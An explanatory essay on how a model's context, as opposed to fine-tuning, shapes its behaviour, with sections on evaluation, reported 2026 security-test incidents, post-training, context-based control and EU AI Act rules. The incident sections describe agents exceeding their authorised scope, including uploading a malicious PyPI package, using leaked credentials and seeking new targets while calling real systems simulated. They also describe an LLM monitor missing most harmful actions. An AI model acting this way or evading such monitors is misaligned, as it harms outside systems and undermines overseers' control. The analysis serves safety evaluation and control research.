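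A dangerous ability that does not appear in a few-shot test may still be there. Testing by fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because a long training run can teach a model something it could not do before. How much these weaknesses matter depends on who might misuse the model. If users can only write prompts, testers mainly need to know what the best prompts and scaffolds can bring out. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them, so the tests should account for fine-tuning.

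Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when the model's hidden ability exceeds the demonstrators'. This was a fairly remote worry in 2024. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, so human demonstrations of those games might not show the best it can do.

### A false statement in the prompt

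In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to find a piece of secret data by breaking into a practice machine. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents show what can happen when a model acts on incorrect context, although they are not cases of few-shot learning, because the incorrect information came from an instruction rather than from examples.

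In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

At first, Anthropic accepted this reasoning, which implied that the models had behaved sensibly given what they had been told and that the set-up was at fault. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September assessment because the context also contained plenty of evidence that the systems were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original session, the model had clearly judged them to be real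 in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

The researchers then edited the stored transcript and reran the model from chosen points. They added signs that the internet was real just before the point where the model had settled on its plan to upload the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload in every rerun, although in 22% the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

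Some reruns began partway through a session that already contained harmful actions. In these, the effect of a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task depended on its position. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, and 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It resembles the fading of personas in long conversations, and the cause may be similar if a model's own recent actions serve as examples of what to do next. The reruns don't show how the model would respond to the same reminder at the start of a session.

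The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth responded to different information. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. An internal research model went looking for new targets after its practice machine shut down. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every rerun that started around the point where it lost the machine. A tester who tried only one of these changes could have misjudged what controls the behaviour of all three models.

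Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It has given the evaluation organisation METR access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

### How far post-training narrows the problem

The usual reply to the argument about contexts is that good post-training makes contexts matter less, because a developer doesn't have to test every prompt if the model has been trained to behave well in nearly all of them. Earlier results give this some support. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted examples that gave other models a villain's persona.

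Newer models also did better in simulations based on the 2026 incidents. Anthropic built an exercise that the models could not solve without going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

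Successive models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect. For a more direct comparison, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through its reinforcement learning and trained it on a wider range of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where only stopping earned a reward. A model grader scored this new version and the released Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The new version averaged about 2.8, and the released one about 4.1. This is fairly good evidence that post-training can make a model handle misleading contexts better, though it rests on 12 invented scenarios.

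Developers wrote these scenarios only after the incidents, when they knew what to look for. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had compared a version trained on early tasks of this kind with one trained without them. The latter scored slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. None of the tests had given the model a task with no permitted solution in a setting that showed signs of being both simulated and real. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out the training tasks.

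Even in the situation tested, a model that does no harm in n independent runs could have a true rate of harm as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 150 runs that is 2%, which would be a lot for an agent in wide use. Another weakness of the simulations is that, in Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how often the same models would mistake a real setting for a simulation.

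Different tests can also give very different impressions of one model. Mowshowitz quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on a set of professional tasks, four times the previous best. It scored well partly because it asked for permission before acting. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned" and says it tends to go beyond what users asked for.

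Post-training therefore lets developers learn more from the same amount of testing, but they still need to test the model under the conditions in which it will be used. Post-training also changes the weights, so developers have to repeat old tests on the new model.

### Controlling a model through its context

Adapting a model through its context has advantages for control. People can read, correct and remove demonstrations and instructions as easily as they can an agent's notes, and can store them with the outputs. They can also find out what caused an action by changing one passage and running the model again, as Anthropic did with the scope reminder.

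Developers can also search stored contexts. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic had software scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. The search found no further cases as severe as the four. But the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a whole set with internet access, so the usefulness of a complete log depends on how well developers search it.

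Testers may also be unable to see parts of the context. In ARC Prize's adapted set-up, they cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's software carries from one request to the next. Summaries cause a different problem, because they replace the context with a shorter one that nobody has checked. Late in the Mythos 5 session, the model almost never acknowledged possible real-world effects when the researchers paused it and asked. Just after the software summarised the session for the second time, the model acknowledged them in about 40% of its answers.

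Models' sensitivity to context also makes them easier to misuse, because examples of harmful answers can weaken their refusals. Instructions to put safety first can counteract some bad examples, but Mythos 5's response to the scope reminder suggests that an agent in a long session may need such instructions repeated just before a risky step.

A language model used as a monitor can fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested one on the stored Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when its context included the model's reasoning, apparently because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

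Restrictions outside the context are more dependable for actions that could do serious damage. An agent without a network connection can't upload a package, whatever its prompt contains. Software can also check each action before it runs, but the share it blocks varies. The classifier in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of those by the internal research model, whose session looked more like a normal exercise.

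### Rules that count training

Legal rules often treat training a model differently from adapting it through context. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

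Few companies will reach that threshold. For a model trained on 7 trillion tokens, a third of the computation is roughly 2.3 trillion tokens of further training. The fine-tuning run in the earlier cost example used 1.8 million, less than a millionth of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does reach the threshold only has to document its own changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life and never creates a new model.

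A company that changes only a model's context does no training, so it almost certainly does not become the model's provider. The Commission's FAQ, as of April 2026, refers to "modifying or fine-tuning a model" and does not discuss prompts. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission still assesses individual cases. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

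Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points between the two set-ups with no training, while a training run that uses a lot of computation might change little more than a model's tone. But a company can work out how much computation it will use before training starts, and the rule means small developers don't have to document a whole model they did not build. A duty to register every new context would be unworkable, because the context changes with every request.

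Changes of context therefore fall mainly under the rules for AI systems, which are the products that companies build around models. The Act requires model providers to tell these companies what a model can and can't do, so that the companies can meet their own obligations. Providers of the most capable models must also carry out adversarial testing, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. But if a bank adds 50 sorted complaints and a payment tool to a model's context, the model's developer will not have tested that combination, and the bank is in the best position to test it.
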